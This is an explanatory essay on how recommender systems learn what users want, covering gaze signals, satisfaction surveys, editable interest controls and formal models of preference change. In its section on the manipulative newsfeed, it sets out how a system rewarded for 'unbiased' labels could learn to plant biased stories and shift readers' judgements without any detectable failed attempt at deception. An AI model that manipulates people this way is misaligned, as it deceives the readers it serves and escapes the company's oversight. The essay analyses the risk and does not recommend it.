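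Hu and his co-authors acknowledged in 2008 that the standard test measures how well a model predicts future behaviour, which isn't the purpose of a recommender. They saw no way to evaluate how well a recommender serves its real purpose without in-depth user studies and surveys. A model that predicted every quarrel a man watches at half past eleven would get full marks on the held-out data, whether he was glad of those evenings or regretted them.

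## Laboratory studies of gaze, pupil and movement signals in VR and AR

Someone browsing for a film may consider six and choose one. An ordinary log records only the choice, but an eye tracker could also record the other five. Virtual reality (VR) headsets replace the wearer's view with a computer-generated one, and augmented reality (AR) glasses add images to the real view. Some of these devices contain eye trackers and movement sensors that take dozens of readings a second without any effort from the wearer. Researchers have therefore tested whether these readings can make up for scarce clicks and survey answers.

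### What the devices record

Apple's Vision Pro headset projects invisible light patterns onto each eye and films them with infrared cameras, according to Apple's *Eyes, Hands & Privacy* (2025). Software then works out where the wearer is looking. Close-up images of the eye can also show pupil size. Headsets track the head too, to redraw the scene whenever the wearer moves, and most track the hands or hand-held controllers.

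Meta's wristband picks up electrical signals from the muscles. It has 48 electrodes, and Meta trained its software on data from more than 6,500 people (heise online's *Meta turns the wrist into a computer interface*). The software combines the muscle signals with motion readings to turn gestures into commands. For example, a pinch might start music (Meta's *Wrist Input Privacy Notice* (2026)). For a recommender, these commands are mostly equivalent to clicks.

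A headset without an eye tracker can still reveal roughly where someone is looking, because people tend to turn their heads towards what they look at. *Gaze Prediction in Virtual Reality Without Eye Tracking* (2026) estimates gaze from head movements and the contents of the scene.

### From a gaze trace to a predicted choice

The processing is easiest to follow on a flat screen. For *RecGaze*, de Leon-Martinez (2025) recorded the gaze of people choosing films from carousels, the rows of pictures that scroll sideways on services such as Netflix. *Riding the Carousel* (2025) analyses the same data and describes the steps. The tracker took 90 readings a second with an error of less than one degree, or about a centimetre on a screen 60 centimetres away. Software grouped the readings into fixations, periods when the eye stays almost still, and ignored the fast jumps between them. The dataset leaves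 out fixations shorter than 60 milliseconds, about five readings, because such a brief look probably involves little thought. It links each remaining fixation to the film at that point on the screen. In VR this link is automatic because the software placed every object.

The next step is to summarize the fixations as features, such as the time spent on each film and the number of times the person came back to it. Researchers then need some labels, usually choices that people made. A simple model for a choice between films A and B is

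$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(w_t\,(t_A - t_B) + w_n\,(n_A - n_B)\big)$$

where $t$ is the viewing time in seconds, $n$ is the number of returns, and $\sigma$ again maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The software sets the weights $w_t$ and $w_n$ to fit the recorded choices. Suppose they come out at 0.8 and 0.3. Someone who looks at A for one second longer than at B, and returns to it one more time, then has a predicted probability of $\sigma(1.1)$, or 75%, of choosing A. The same weights give a prediction for people and pairs of films without a recorded choice.

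Some newer models do not use hand-made features. *STARE* (2025) uses the raw positions of both eyes, recorded 50 times a second, to predict which of four laptops a shopper will choose.

### Telling searchers from browsers

Pfeiffer, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2020), in *Eye-Tracking-Based Classification of Information Search Behavior Using Machine Learning*, tried to infer from eye-tracking data whether shoppers were looking for something in particular or just browsing. The distinction matters for a recommender because, in an additional study by the same team, browsers wanted product recommendations and discounts, while people with a goal preferred filters.

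In the VR experiment, 29 students stood in front of a projected supermarket shelf with 24 kinds of muesli. Some had to find one for a friend who likes raisins, dislikes chocolate and wants few calories, and only one product qualified. The others had to get an overview, think about what mattered to them and then buy something. In the second experiment, 20 shoppers did similar tasks in a real supermarket, in front of shelves with 76 to 202 products. Technical failures left 50 usable recordings from VR and 61 from the supermarket.

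Their best method classified the shopper's aim correctly 80% of the time in VR and 85% in the supermarket, compared with about 50% for a random guess. After 15 seconds it reached 70% and 75%. The supermarket model used only the number of products a person had looked at and how much the length of their fixations varied. People with a goal looked at fewer products, and their fixations varied more in length, probably because they scanned the shelf with short glances and then spent longer checking a label.

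These accuracies are probably too high. The researchers tried all 9,108 combinations of up to four of their 22 measures and kept the one that did best on the same few dozen recordings. If 9,108 models guessed independently at random on 50 cases, the best of them would typically get about 76% right. The real combinations overlap heavily, so the inflation must be smaller than that. In the VR experiment, each student also had the same aim in front of both shelves. The researchers treated the recordings as independent and tested each on a model trained on the rest, so a model could have scored higher by identifying the student. Because students who were only browsing finished sooner, about 60% of those still shopping after 100 seconds had a goal, so 50% is too low a baseline for the later predictions.

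There is probably still a real signal. Both measures in the supermarket model were also among the four in the VR model, and in the supermarket each shopper had both aims in turn, so recognizing the person would have helped much less. I trust the paper's higher figures, 90% and 92%, much less, because Pfeiffer and colleagues picked the best combination separately for every second after seeing the results.

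The researchers acknowledge that the instructions may also have helped, because telling people to get an "overview" encourages them to look at many products, which is what the model counted.

### Predicting the choice itself

*Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation* (2026) examines something closer to a product preference than an aim is. Thirty people compared a total of 1,800 pairs of AI-generated images and chose the image they preferred in each. Using gaze alone, a model identified the preferred image 75.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers tested the model only on people whose data it had not trained on, so the result should carry over to new users, at least for this task. Where people looked first had no predictive value; the signal emerged while they were deciding.

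*Enhancing Preference Detection using Eye Movement Cascade and Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) reports a score of 0.90 for its best single model, 0.914 after one layer of combining models, and 0.929 after two. If these are shares of correct predictions, the smallest test set that could produce all three scores has 70 cases, and at that size each layer would have added one correct prediction. The researchers plan to move on to product images and online shops, where the task may well be harder.

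Both studies use gaze to predict the choice that follows. A recommender gains little from that, because it will get the click a moment later anyway. Gaze would be more useful for items that people consider and don't choose, but most items in a feed are unwanted, whereas a forced choice between two images in the laboratory always includes a preferred one. Suppose a person would want 40 of 1,000 items, and a detector correctly classifies 75% of the wanted items and 75% of the unwanted ones. It flags 30 wanted items and 240 unwanted ones, so only one flagged item in nine is wanted. That is still almost three times better than picking at random, and a ranker could use it as one weak signal among many.

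Gaze data can also help identify the dislikes missing from behaviour logs, because an eye tracker can often distinguish a programme that someone rejected from one they never noticed. Without a tracker, engineers have to guess which items a user examined. *Following the Eye-Tracking Evidence* (2026) used the RecGaze data to check assumptions that engineers had borrowed from web search, and found that those assumptions fail on carousels. Wrong guesses about what users saw would also distort any propensity weights based on those guesses.

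### What movement reveals

Head and hand movements provide little direct information about which film someone wants, but a good deal about who the person is. In *Inferring Private Personal Attributes of Virtual Reality Users*, Nair and colleagues (2023) surveyed 1,006 VR users about their background, habits and health, and tried to predict their answers from their recorded movements in *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice blocks in time to music. They report that simple models could infer more than 40 attributes accurately and consistently.

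The chance level differs between attributes. If 10% of players have a health condition, a model that always predicts "no" is right 90% of the time, so raw accuracy means little without the base rate. The players also all did the same energetic activity, which makes them easier to compare with one another than if they had been watching films.

Movement can also identify individuals. *Deep Motion Masking for Secure, Usable, and Scalable Real-Time Anonymization* (2023) lists many such studies, including one that recognized 70% of 232 people in a virtual classroom, where a random guess would be right 0.4% of the time. For recommenders, these results matter mainly with new users. Someone who opens a new account might not start with an empty history if their movements reveal their age or link them to an old account.

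### Whether people want what they look at

People often look at things for reasons other than liking them. Sudden movements, threats and the brightest picture on a shelf all draw the eye, and small print takes longer to read whether or not the reader likes the product. Pupil size is just as hard to interpret, because pupils widen in dim light, under mental effort and with excitement, which can be unpleasant, as when someone watches a frightening trailer and wants it to stop. Software can correct for the brightness of what it displayed, but pupil size alone doesn't distinguish fear from delight.

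In the muesli experiment, the students with a goal were shopping for a friend, so a student who studied the calorie count on a packet of raisin muesli may have disliked raisins himself. His gaze reflected the task he had been given. Tasks also partly determine where people look in most real shopping, since they buy presents, compare prices and check for allergens.

Gaze also depends on an item's position. In the RecGaze data, people's gaze concentrated towards the top left of the page, in the F-shaped pattern familiar from web search. The researchers had arranged the rows in random order, so the best films were not systematically at the top. A model that treated viewing time as a direct measure of preference would overestimate how much people like whatever appears in the top left.

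Gaze can still be informative. Pfeiffer and colleagues cite research in which the number of fixations on a product correlated strongly with how much the person valued it. But in that research people were comparing products to buy, whereas someone who regrets watching quarrels would still have looked at them for a long time.

### Changing choices by steering gaze

In *Gaze bias both reflects and influences preference*, Shimojo, Simion and colleagues (2003) showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. People looked at both faces equally at first, then gradually shifted their gaze towards the one they eventually chose, a pattern the researchers called the gaze cascade. When people judged the shape of the faces instead, the shift was significantly weaker.

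In a second series of experiments, the researchers controlled how long people looked at each face. People tended to choose the face they had looked at for longer. Longer exposure without longer gaze did not have this effect. Looking may therefore help to form a preference, rather than only accompany one that already exists.

Later researchers have questioned how closely the pattern is tied to liking. As Mitsuda (2014) explains, the gaze cascade model predicts a stronger shift when people choose the item they like most than when they choose the one they dislike most. If the shift were equally strong in both cases, it would reflect the act of choosing more than attraction. The steering experiments also used faces, and participants paid nothing and had little reason to care about the outcome, so the results don't establish that a shop could sell people products they don't want by directing their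 gaze.

This finding means that a recommender can distort the data it learns from. Suppose a headset app plays a trailer whenever the wearer's gaze rests on a poster. The movement holds the wearer's gaze, and the longer look makes them slightly more likely to choose the film, so long looks predict choices in the app's log. The app would then treat gaze as a more reliable measure of preference, partly because it had influenced that preference. Developers could measure this influence by randomly choosing which posters move and comparing how often people pick the moving and still ones.

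Software in VR can also control where artificial characters look. People come to like an object more after seeing someone else look at it, and Manera (2014) studied whether this depends on believing that the other person can see the object. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest that a virtual sales agent could approach customers whose gaze indicates that they need help. They also propose using gaze to identify customers who are only browsing, and offering them coupons to persuade them to buy. Their third proposal is to detect price sensitivity from how often people look at price tags, which a shop could use to set individual prices.

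### What Apple and Meta allow

The Apple Vision Pro does not share eye input with Apple, apps or websites. Apple's stated reason, in its privacy overview, is that where people look can reveal links they almost clicked. Apps receive only the wearer's selections from eye input, so a recommender on this headset gets roughly what it would get from a mouse. Apps can also receive hand movements if the user gives permission.

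Meta allows more use of eye-tracking data. According to its *Eye Tracking Privacy Notice* (2025), the Quest Pro headset deletes images of the eyes after calculating gaze direction, but apps can receive that direction in real time if the user agrees. Users can also choose to share additional data about how they use the headset, including eye-tracking data, which Meta uses to help personalize their experiences.

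Meta's *Developer Data Use Policy* (2026) lets developers use a user's gaze, hand, body and face data to run an app or improve it for that user. They may not sell the data, use it for advertising, send it to Meta's advertising tools or use it to identify anyone. An app that used gaze to choose which of its own videos to show next would seem to comply if the user had agreed and the app's privacy policy disclosed this use.

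The limits on Meta's own advertising are less clear. Meta (2025) states in its headset privacy policy that it bases ads and content suggestions on a user's profile and "activity", such as purchases, downloads and time spent in apps. The policy lists eye tracking under a separate heading, but a general clause, worded broadly enough to include gaze, allows Meta to use information from its VR products for ads. KnowTechie quotes Meta's head of global affairs as saying that the company would need data to know whether people engage with an ad, but would not sell eye-tracking data to advertisers.

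Neither these documents nor the studies above describe a deployed recommender that trains on gaze. Companies seldom publish every input to their rankers, so this is only weak evidence that none exists.

### From an experiment to daily use

The eye trackers did not work for everyone in these experiments. Pfeiffer and colleagues excluded students with glasses or heavy eye makeup, and in the supermarket they dropped three of 20 shoppers because the tracker could not locate their gaze accurately enough. Headsets have improved since those 2015 recordings, but a recommender that relies on gaze could still work less well for people whose eyes are harder to track.

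The participants also knew that researchers were recording their eyes, and most tasks lasted a few minutes. Someone who wears a headset every evening will look away to answer a question, fall asleep in front of a film, or stare at nothing while thinking about work. He may also learn that the app responds to his gaze and start to control where he looks, much as people avoid clicking on things they don't want to see more of.

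The most useful experiment still to be done would compare two versions of a recommender in the same headset app, one trained on clicks alone and one on clicks and gaze. The developers would randomly assign users to a version and ask them the next day whether they were glad they had watched what they did. If gaze mainly reflects what catches the eye, the version trained on it could increase viewing time without making users any happier with what they watched.

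## Survey answers compared with engagement

A company that doesn't trust its click data can ask people what they want to see. In *Optimizing the news feed* (December 2016), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that a service such as Facebook collect users' considered judgements about what it shows them, train a model to predict their judgements of everything else, and rank the whole feed by those predictions. Of the four meanings of "preference", he wanted the feed to serve users' judgement on reflection.

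### A forecast from 2016

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI, asked in the comments why Facebook would do this. Christiano replied that companies care about their public image, especially among people they hope to hire, and that he thought this change would cost little advertising revenue. He added that some owners and engineers will accept a modest cost to make the world better. He also gave a probability of more than 50% that within five years a Google or Facebook service would run "detailed surveys" of what users want to see and "explicitly" optimize for the answers.

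Wei Dai answered that Facebook already surveyed users about their feeds and had come to treat the answers as one of several measures, alongside engagement and revenue. He expected the company to serve users' preferences only as far as this didn't noticeably hurt its profits.

Christiano also expected that in the long run services like Facebook would maximize total welfare and take a share of it as payment. Wei Dai objected that many economic models, including the standard model of monopoly, reach an equilibrium that does not maximize total welfare.

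Within the five years, both companies did something like what Christiano had forecast. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) cites a 2019 paper on how YouTube predicts survey answers with a neural network and uses the predictions in ranking. It also cites a 2021 post in which Facebook described models that predict whether users would call a post "worth your time" or "inspirational".

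Whether the forecast came true depends on how one reads "detailed" and "explicitly optimizes". These surveys mostly ask one question about one item, and the predicted answer is one term in a formula full of predicted clicks and likes. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) still called the platforms' use of stated preferences minimal. If one term is enough, Christiano was right, but Facebook already came close to meeting the condition on the day he made the forecast. If he meant a feed that mainly follows people's considered judgement, neither company is known to have built one by 2021.

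Wei Dai's expectation describes the outcome better, though he got one detail wrong. He thought Facebook would hesitate to predict each user's preferences because critics would accuse it of creating filter bubbles, but its parent company now makes those predictions.

### Meta's interest survey

In January 2026 Meta described its User True Interest Survey model, or UTIS. Every day Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers of its short videos, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", and they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta argues that a good match depends on a video's sound, mood and style as well as its topic.

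Facebook's main ranking model already predicts many reactions for each user and video. UTIS is a small extra layer that takes these predictions as inputs, together with some new data about the user and the video. It trains on the survey answers, which Meta reduces to yes or no, and outputs the probability of a yes. It might learn, for instance, that videos with a long predicted watch time and a low predicted chance of a like tend to disappoint. A few thousand answers a day can be enough for this because the layer has little to learn from scratch. (Kuaishou's EASQ, by contrast, adjusts an early layer of the ranker itself.)

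But two videos with the same predicted reactions and the same data get the same UTIS score. If a man watches quarrels to the end every night and regrets it, this layer still treats him as a satisfied viewer, unless other people who behave the same way have given such videos low ratings.

Meta compared UTIS with an older rule that guessed interests from behaviour. It reported three measures:

- Precision is the share of the videos labelled as matches that users also rated as matches. It rose from 48.3% to 63.2%.
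- Recall is the share of the users' matches that the model found. It rose from 45.4% to 66.1%.
- Accuracy is the share of all videos, matches or not, that the model labelled correctly. It rose from 59.5% to 71.5%.

These figures are consistent with each other only if about 39% of the videos in the test were matches. That gives roughly these counts per 1,000 videos.

| | Old rule | UTIS |
|---|---|---|
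| Matches labelled as matches | 179 | 260 |
| Non-matches labelled as matches | 191 | 151 |
| Matches missed | 215 | 134 |
| Non-matches labelled correctly | 415 | 455 |

Precision rose by 15 points, from 48.3%, and accuracy rose by 12 points, to 71.5%. Comparing the old precision with the new accuracy would wrongly suggest a gain of 23 points. The two measures also have different baselines. Labelling videos at random would give a precision of 39%, so the old rule was somewhat better than chance on that measure. Labelling every video a non-match would give an accuracy of 61%, which is higher than the old rule's accuracy.

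A highly developed recommender had presumably chosen these videos for these viewers, yet they rated only 39% of them as a match. That share depends on where Meta drew the line between yes and no, and the test videos may not be typical of the feed, so it is only a rough sign of how much the old ranking could be improved.

Facebook now gives a modest boost to videos with a high UTIS score and demotes those with a low one. It also uses the scores earlier, when it gathers candidate videos. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%. Total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of content rules fell by 0.34%. Meta's announcement doesn't give the test's length or margins of error.

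Meta trained and judged the model on the same survey question, so the better ratings show that the extrapolation works. The rise in engagement is more surprising, because following people's answers should have reduced engagement if those answers conflicted sharply with their behaviour. The improvement in both suggests that the old ranking was also missing many videos that people would have watched and liked.

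### Asking people whether they will come back

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, compared three survey questions on a feed of recommended videos. Users in 18 countries answered them between December 2024 and January 2025. The questions appeared after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped, which avoids the gap in Kuaishou's survey. The researchers used propensity weights to correct for differences between users who responded and those who didn't.

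They then tested whether an answer helps predict if the user comes back the next day and watches more than a minimal number of videos. Their baseline model already used the user's activity over the past 28 days, their behaviour that day, the topic of the video and some demographic data.

| Question added to the basic model | Answers | Correlation with the return question | Correct predictions of next-day return |
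|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 78.0% |
| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 63,708 | | 83.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 76,263 | 0.63 | 78.0% |
| To what extent does this video match your interests? | 58,872 | 0.58 | 78.2% |

A correlation of 0.63 means that two sets of answers share about 40% of their variation, so the questions overlap but are far from interchangeable. The overlap also depends on the subject, as answers to the return question were closer to those for "worth your time" on videos about learning or home repairs, and closer to those for interest on videos about celebrities and fashion.

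Only the return question improved the predictions significantly. For users with little history, it raised from 0.63 to 0.70 the probability that the model would rank someone who came back above someone who didn't. Guessing gives 0.5.

One answer about one video can carry a lot of information, but some of it may have nothing to do with the video. A person who is about to go on holiday or has decided to delete the app will answer "very unlikely" after any video. Her answer predicts her absence, but it can't help a ranker choose between two videos. To separate the video's effect from her circumstances, researchers could ask the same person about several videos and keep only the differences between her answers.

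Bakhshi and her co-authors did put the answers to use in ranking. They trained a simple model to predict $\hat p$, the probability of a favourable answer to the return question, and changed each video's score as follows:

$$\text{new score} = \text{old score} + \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } \hat p > 0.76 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.38 \le \hat p \le 0.76 \\ -\beta\,(0.38 - \hat p) & \text{if } \hat p < 0.38 \end{cases}$$

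The upper threshold was chosen so that 80% of boosted videos would get a favourable answer. The lower threshold is less strict, at 60%, so about 40% of demoted videos would not deserve demotion.

In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. For someone who opens the app ten times a day, that is about one extra session a year. The question was designed to bring people back, but its clearest effect was to reduce negative reactions. Reported content fell by 1.36%, and taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6%. (The paper gives these changes as percentages in one place and percentage points in another.)

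The return question asks users to predict whether they will return, which is what the company wants them to do. The man who watches quarrels at night could honestly answer "very likely" and still wish that he wouldn't. The question can be defended using the potato-chip model of Kleinberg and his co-authors, in which the considered self decides whether to open the app again, so returning is better evidence of what a person values than staying. But that argument fails for someone who returns out of habit, and Meta's data can't separate habit from value. Bakhshi and colleagues accept that their results do not establish any longer-run value to users.

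A company's goal can also affect which survey question it uses. "Was this video worth your time?" comes closer to asking for the user's own evaluation, but the answers didn't improve predictions of whether users would return the next day, so a team with a retention target would have good reason to drop the question.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

The best independent comparison of survey answers and engagement comes from Twitter, now X. Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded and hid the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like each one.

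The chronological timeline is a useful comparison because it reflects whom the user chose to follow. If people follow angry accounts, both timelines will contain angry posts. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and they measured the differences in standard deviations of the chronological timeline.

| Engagement-based timeline compared with the chronological one | Difference |
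|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

If anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average tweet in the engagement-based timeline angrier than about 68% of tweets in the chronological one. Under the same assumption for how welcome tweets were, a difference of 0.06 would make the average engagement-based tweet more welcome than only about 52% of chronological ones.

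Twitter's internal experiments had already shown that people spend more time on Twitter with the engagement-based timeline. So the ranking kept people there longer while showing them political tweets they wanted less than those in a timeline of only the accounts they followed. This is good evidence that engagement and stated preference differ, but the difference is limited to politics. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

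The researchers built a third timeline for each person from the answers. They gave each of the roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. This timeline contained less anger, sadness, anxiety and partisan hostility than the engagement-based one, and more happiness.

Hostility fell mostly because the new timeline contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents, and so fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. People's views of the two sides after reading did not differ significantly between the third timeline and the engagement-based one. A feed that gives people what they ask for could therefore become both more pleasant and more one-sided. Milli and her co-authors partly remedied this by choosing tweets without hostility when several had the same score. This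 greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side.

The pool of twenty tweets limits these results, because half of them were selected for engagement. Users might welcome civil posts from opponents, but the pool may have held few. The third timeline also used people's actual answers, while a real feed would have to predict them for millions of posts. It would make errors like UTIS's, so the benefit would probably be smaller. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also captured only one moment, so it can't show whether either timeline changes people over time.

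### What the answers miss

Tom Cunningham, an economist who has worked on ranking at social media companies, is less hopeful about surveys. In his experience, the answers to most such questions correlate strongly with engagement, and often negatively with more objective measures of quality. People often rate misinformation as "informative" or "worth my time". A reader who knew that a claim was false would not have found it informative, so surveys can correct for impulse but not for a user's lack of knowledge.

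Bakhshi and her co-authors seem to contradict him, but their results leave room for a moderate relationship between survey answers and engagement. They found that the return question's mutual information (a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps predict another) with each engagement signal was below 0.15. For two quantities that follow bell curves, mutual information of 0.15 corresponds to a correlation of 0.4 to 0.5, depending on the unit. Their ranking model also predicts the answers largely from behaviour, which would be impossible if the two were unrelated.

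A second problem is timing. Meta asks its questions right after the video, a moment Bakhshi and her co-authors chose because the viewer's emotional response is still fresh. That helps people remember the video, but it is close to the opposite of what Christiano proposed. At a quarter to midnight, the man might sincerely say that a quarrel matches his interests "a great deal", then answer differently the next morning. Even if each of his forty minutes was worth his time on its own, the lost sleep may make the whole evening a mistake, which no question about a single video can detect.

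Surveys alone can't show whether a feed has changed what people want. If someone comes to enjoy quarrels after months of seeing them in a feed, their survey answers will change along with their behaviour. A company that tracked only the ratings would conclude that the user was satisfied and the model had improved.

The companies also choose the survey questions, and so which of their users' opinions to measure. According to Cunningham, platforms often try several wordings and keep the one whose answers agree best with their internal measures of quality and of sensitive content, such as hate speech and nudity. This is why they ask users questions like whether a post is "good for the world".

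Despite his doubts, Cunningham also reports evidence in favor of surveys. Facebook asked people whether they would like to see more posts like the one they were viewing, and using the answers in ranking apparently raised both retention and many objective measures of quality. The 2024 review by Cunningham and colleagues came out of a workshop with 18 experts from seven platforms. According to Milli and colleagues, the group agreed that survey answers usually correlate with measures of rule-breaking content, and that using them in ranking can improve retention. Meta's two tests fit this pattern, with fewer violations in one and fewer reports in the other.

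So surveys can clearly improve a feed, at least by the companies' measures. It is harder to know how much improvement companies forgo. A company has little reason to launch a change that raises quality but lowers retention, or to publish a paper about it. The published successes therefore come mostly from changes that benefit both users and companies, and they provide little evidence about changes that would help users but hurt the company.

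### Controls that users can edit

Users can sometimes use controls to tell the system what they want, without waiting for a survey question. Platform staff told the Partnership on AI that very few users ever adjust these controls. Those who do often struggle. The title of a 2022 Mozilla study of YouTube's buttons describes them as "ineffective".

Instagram's "Your Algorithm" takes less effort, because it starts with a list of interests that the user only has to correct. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it at Meta. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests in plain words, such as "painting" or "reality TV". The software then checks each interest against past activity and drops any with fewer than three supporting events. The user can remove an interest or add a new one, and later inferences can't override that choice.

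In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5% of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting an interest, given for 41% of rejections, was that they had viewed such content without being interested in it. These cases make up roughly one in twenty of all displayed interests. This share directly measures how often watching misled the system, but it is probably an underestimate, because the man who watches quarrels would have to agree that "quarrels" accurately describes his viewing, whether or not he wants more of them.

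The edits affect which videos people see. On the day that people added interests, the average user received a matching video for 79.6% of them. Some of those videos would have arrived anyway, so Meta also ran a randomized test in which it switched off the parts of the system that respond to new interests. The share of new interests that received a match was 33.5 percentage points higher with all of those parts on than with them off. Of that increase, 13.7 points came from finding extra candidate videos, 11.1 from reserving places near the top of the feed, and 8.7 from raising the candidates' scores.

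Removing an interest is less reliable. A stronger filter cut the same-day reappearance of unwanted topics by 11.8% compared with the existing filter, so the existing one was letting some through.

People liked 11.55% of the videos they had asked for, compared with 9.90% of the other recommendations they saw, and gave more than twice as many positive taps for each negative one. But they also skipped the requested videos within three seconds slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. Guo and colleagues present these as descriptive comparisons, so the differences may come from the kinds of videos involved.

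One explanation is that the system is still bad at finding good painting videos for someone who has never watched any. If so, viewing time should rise as it learns. Another is that people ask for what they would like to be interested in, then watch something else. In that case the gap would remain, like the difference between what the man said at breakfast and what he did in the evening.

Instagram's ordinary ranking model continues to train on people's responses. If people keep watching less of the content they asked for, the model may learn to rank that content lower, while the part of the system that tracks declared interests keeps adding it back.

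## Formal models and simulations of preference change

A recommender can serve people badly even if their preferences never change, for a statistical reason that matters more as the system chooses from more items.

### A fixed user and a wide search

An item's score is its value to the user plus an error, so either a high value or a large error can put it at the top of the ranking. If value and error follow bell curves of the same width, on average half of the winner's lead over a typical item is error. Searching more items still helps the user in that case, because the winner's value rises along with its error.

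Searching more items stops helping if a few items have very large errors. Suppose 99% of a pool consists of ordinary items, whose value to the user varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the ranker's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.5. The other 1% are quarrels, which are worth −1 to the user but hold attention so well that the ranker gives them a score of 5. If the ranker picks the best of ten random items, the user gets an average value of about 1.15, because usually none of the ten is a quarrel. If it picks the best of 1,000, the user almost always gets a quarrel, since only about four ordinary items in a million score as high. The user now loses value on average, even though the ranker is as accurate as before. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people aim at it.

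In the two-selves model of Kleinberg and colleagues, impulse could cause such large errors. It adds $p/(1-p)$ items to a session, and these items are the proxy's error. Their number grows without limit as $p$ approaches 1.

With the earlier values, $\bar v = 1.5$ and $W = 1$, a platform might choose between two mixes of content. The first has $q = 0.92$ and $p = 0.5$, which gives sessions of 13.5 items and a net benefit of 5.25. The second has $q = 0.90$ and $p = 0.82$, which gives sessions of 14.6 items and a net benefit of 0.44. A platform that maximizes session length picks the second mix, which adds about one item per session but cuts the net benefit by over 90%. The benefit is still positive, so the user keeps coming back and the platform can't detect the loss from retention.

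Kleinberg and his co-authors call the set of available content mixes the content manifold. Moving across it in one direction is like refilling a bowl of salad, and moving in another is like refilling a bowl of chips, which people often struggle to stop eating. The same feature can therefore help or harm depending on the platform's current mix. Autoplay, for example, does little damage if the next video is one that people can easily stop watching. People also differ in what they find hard to stop consuming, just as some can't stop eating nuts and others can.

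### The manipulative newsfeed

If a user's judgement can change, a system can also raise its score by changing that judgement. A thought experiment from 2019 shows how this could happen without sophisticated planning, in a system that manipulates people from the start and never tells a lie. It came out of a debate about whether people would catch a deceptive AI early, because its first lies would be clumsy.

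A company accused of bias promises to show only unbiased news. Readers can label each story "biased" or "unbiased", and the company trains a system to collect as many "unbiased" labels as possible. The labels are only a proxy for actual bias, because readers have biases of their own. So the system learns to choose stories that seem unbiased to each reader, which already differs from what the company promised.

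The company then decides that the system should plan further ahead and rewards it for the labels it collects over a month. Let $b(s;\theta)$ be how biased a story $s$ seems to a person with beliefs $\theta$. The system chooses a story $s^h_t$ for each person $h$ at each time $t$ so as to minimize

$$\mathbb E \sum_{k=0}^{\tau}\sum_{h} b\big(s^h_{t+k};\,\theta^h_{t+k}\big)$$

where $\tau$ is the planning horizon. Today's story affects this sum in two ways. It gets a label today, and it may change the reader's beliefs, which affects the labels on later stories.

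With billions of readers, random variation will sometimes place one blatantly biased story among twenty others. Some readers will then find the others fair by comparison. This effect needn't be large to increase the number of "unbiased" labels. Suppose a reader normally labels 14 of 20 stories "unbiased". If the system replaces one story with a blatantly biased one that never gets the label, it still receives 14 labels if the reader gives them to 74% of the other 19 stories instead of the usual 70%.

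At first, the system has only found a trick that works on particular people. A flexible enough model can then learn a general rule that takes a description of a person and returns a sequence of recommendations that works on them. The rule can treat two readers with opposite politics the same way, but with different planted stories. The system starts with the people who are easiest to influence, then adjusts the rule for people whose weaknesses are less obvious, and no one sees a failed first attempt at deception at any stage.

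If the company scores whole pages of stories, planting a biased story can raise the score of the page it appears on, so a month-long horizon isn't strictly necessary. If the company scores every story separately and ignores later labels, planting the story only lowers the score.

A single round of ordinary supervised training on fixed data gives a system no such incentive, because a model trained on articles that people have already labelled can't affect those labels. But the repeated retraining and selection of rankers described earlier can bring the incentive back.

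A company ban on planted stories would remove one strategy but leave the reward for all the others in place.

### Russell's claim and its critics

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that systems trained to maximize clicks learn to change people's preferences so that their clicks become more predictable. People with extreme political views are more predictable, he argued, so the systems push users towards extremes. He presented this as already happening and linked it to the resurgence of fascism.

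A system that maximizes clicks gains nothing from predictability alone, since a person who never clicks is perfectly predictable. Russell's argument therefore works only if people with extreme views click more reliably on something the feed can supply. That is plausible, but it is a claim about people and doesn't follow from how the software works.

Critics accept that a capable enough recommender would change its users' preferences, but they doubt that current ones can. They argue that changing a person is hard, so any gain from it would be indistinguishable from noise, or tiny compared with the gain from better matching the tastes people already have. They also distinguish new tastes from new information. A viewer who discovers a channel and then watches all its videos may have wanted such videos all along.

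Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, is sceptical of this style of argument. He considers an armchair theory "only slightly better than a monkey throwing darts" on a question that involves billions of different people, and he would let even medium-quality data override it. He notes that many of the problems people blame on recommenders existed before them. A critic replied that companies have an incentive to invest billions in systems that maximize time on their platforms, which is an obvious reason for concern. Shah answered that this is enough to raise the hypothesis but not to conclude that it is probably true, and that the data he had seen did not favour it.

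Shah's standard seems right for judging how feeds have affected the public. A formal model can still show how large an effect on people would have to be before producing it improved a system's objective.

### A feed with two items

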